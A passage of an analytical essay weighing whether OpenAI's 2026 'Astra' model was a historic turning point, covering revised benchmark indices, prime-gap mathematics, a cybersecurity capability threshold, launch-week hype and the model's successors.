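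Combining many tests avoids this kind of selection, but the result still depends on which tests are included. On the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index that OpenAI cited at launch, Astra scored 61.2, its predecessor Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. Artificial Analysis revised the index within a week, and the new version put Astra level with Fable 5.1 at 53 and 6 points above Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra now appeared clearly better than Sol instead of barely better, although only the index had changed.

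*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Clark also said Astra had improved on Sol by more than Sol had improved on earlier models. His evidence came from tests that OpenAI runs during training, so outsiders could not check it.

### New mathematics from a model on trend

A model can be on trend and still do something that no earlier model could. OpenAI's example was a problem about prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but mathematicians suspect that pairs only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13, never run out. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reported that Astra helped to bring it down to 186. In a result about unusually large gaps between primes, Astra also improved a part that had not changed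 for more than 80 years.

Suppose four successive models can prove bounds of 280, 260, 240 and 220. Mathematicians already know the first two results, and the third only matches Stadlmann's. The fourth model is the first to prove something new, even though it improved on its predecessor by no more than the others did. The threshold for a new result depends on what people already know, which an index of general capability does not include.

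Benchmarks are also badly suited to measuring such an achievement. They usually consist of questions with known answers. Astra had also nearly reached the maximum score on FrontierMath, so a model that solved ten more open problems could gain at most 2.4 points there.

OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians can check whether the results are correct. How much of the work Astra did is less clear from the word "helped". By OpenAI's own account, Astra was not the first model to cross this threshold. The company wrote in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture.

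Computer security provides a clearer case because OpenAI had defined the threshold in advance, while it had no comparable rule for AGI. Under its safety rules, a model's abilities are "critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in this category. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have learned about some of the older flaws in training. It therefore made a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0 percent and Sol scored 5.5 percent. OpenAI both wrote and applied the rule, which is a reason for caution, but it could at least apply the rule before the release.

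### Two historic releases in one week

Mint's columnist saw people hail Fable 5.1 and then Astra, seemingly forgetting their first excitement within 48 hours. Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week.

The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, reports that Astra's launch post received more likes than any earlier OpenAI post. Its writer wondered what miracle the model would have to perform to meet the expectations it had raised, but added that every new model now has this problem.

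Both releases may prove important. But the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, or about a quarter of a point a week, so two clear trend breaks within two days would be surprising. The similar reactions are better evidence of how readily people call a model historic than of either model's importance. If only one of the models is remembered in ten years, those who praised both will be able to say they recognised it immediately. Risi and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of diplomats by also counting the cables that historians later ignored.

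Huang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both thought the moment was important but drew very different conclusions from it. By 6 September Huang had announced AGI, and on that day Pachocki called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns".

For Srijan A, a 29-year-old software developer in Bengaluru, new models were significant in a more modest way because they changed how he planned projects. He told Mint that he used to be reasonably confident when planning work for five engineers over six months. Now, he said, one or two people might be able to do the same work after two more model releases, and he had started to plan in shorter stages. He can judge whether that was sensible by how his projects go, without a historical assessment of the models.

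### Astra's successors, to December 2026

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. It also reports criticism that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation does not explain the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because the adapter helped Astra by preserving its reasoning, and OpenAI says it did not design the two settings for that test.

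In November, less than three months after releasing the model that Brockman had proposed as the first AGI, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In OpenAI's results, reported in InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new Astra beat the September model by 5.2 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percent. OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20 percent (Webtekno, *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*).

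By late 2026 the best ECI score was about 6 points above Astra's. This is compatible with Brockman's prediction, since people still date powered flight to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which others soon surpassed. But anyone who uses Astra to judge a newer model in 2028 will be comparing that model with a system that lost its lead within months.

There is less evidence about how much Astra changed people's work. OpenAI's announcement quoted enthusiastic early users at a legal software company and a trading firm, but OpenAI chose whom to quote. Willison's list of turning points includes that autumn's progress in 3D modelling, one of the skills OpenAI had demonstrated with Astra. But many people may not need the flagship for everyday work. InfoCity reports that OpenAI's employees use Sol as their default model, and that GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a percent of GPT-6.2 Astra on a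 programming test at about a fifth of the cost.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If that ability turns out to matter most, people in 2028 may date the change to November 2026 instead of September.
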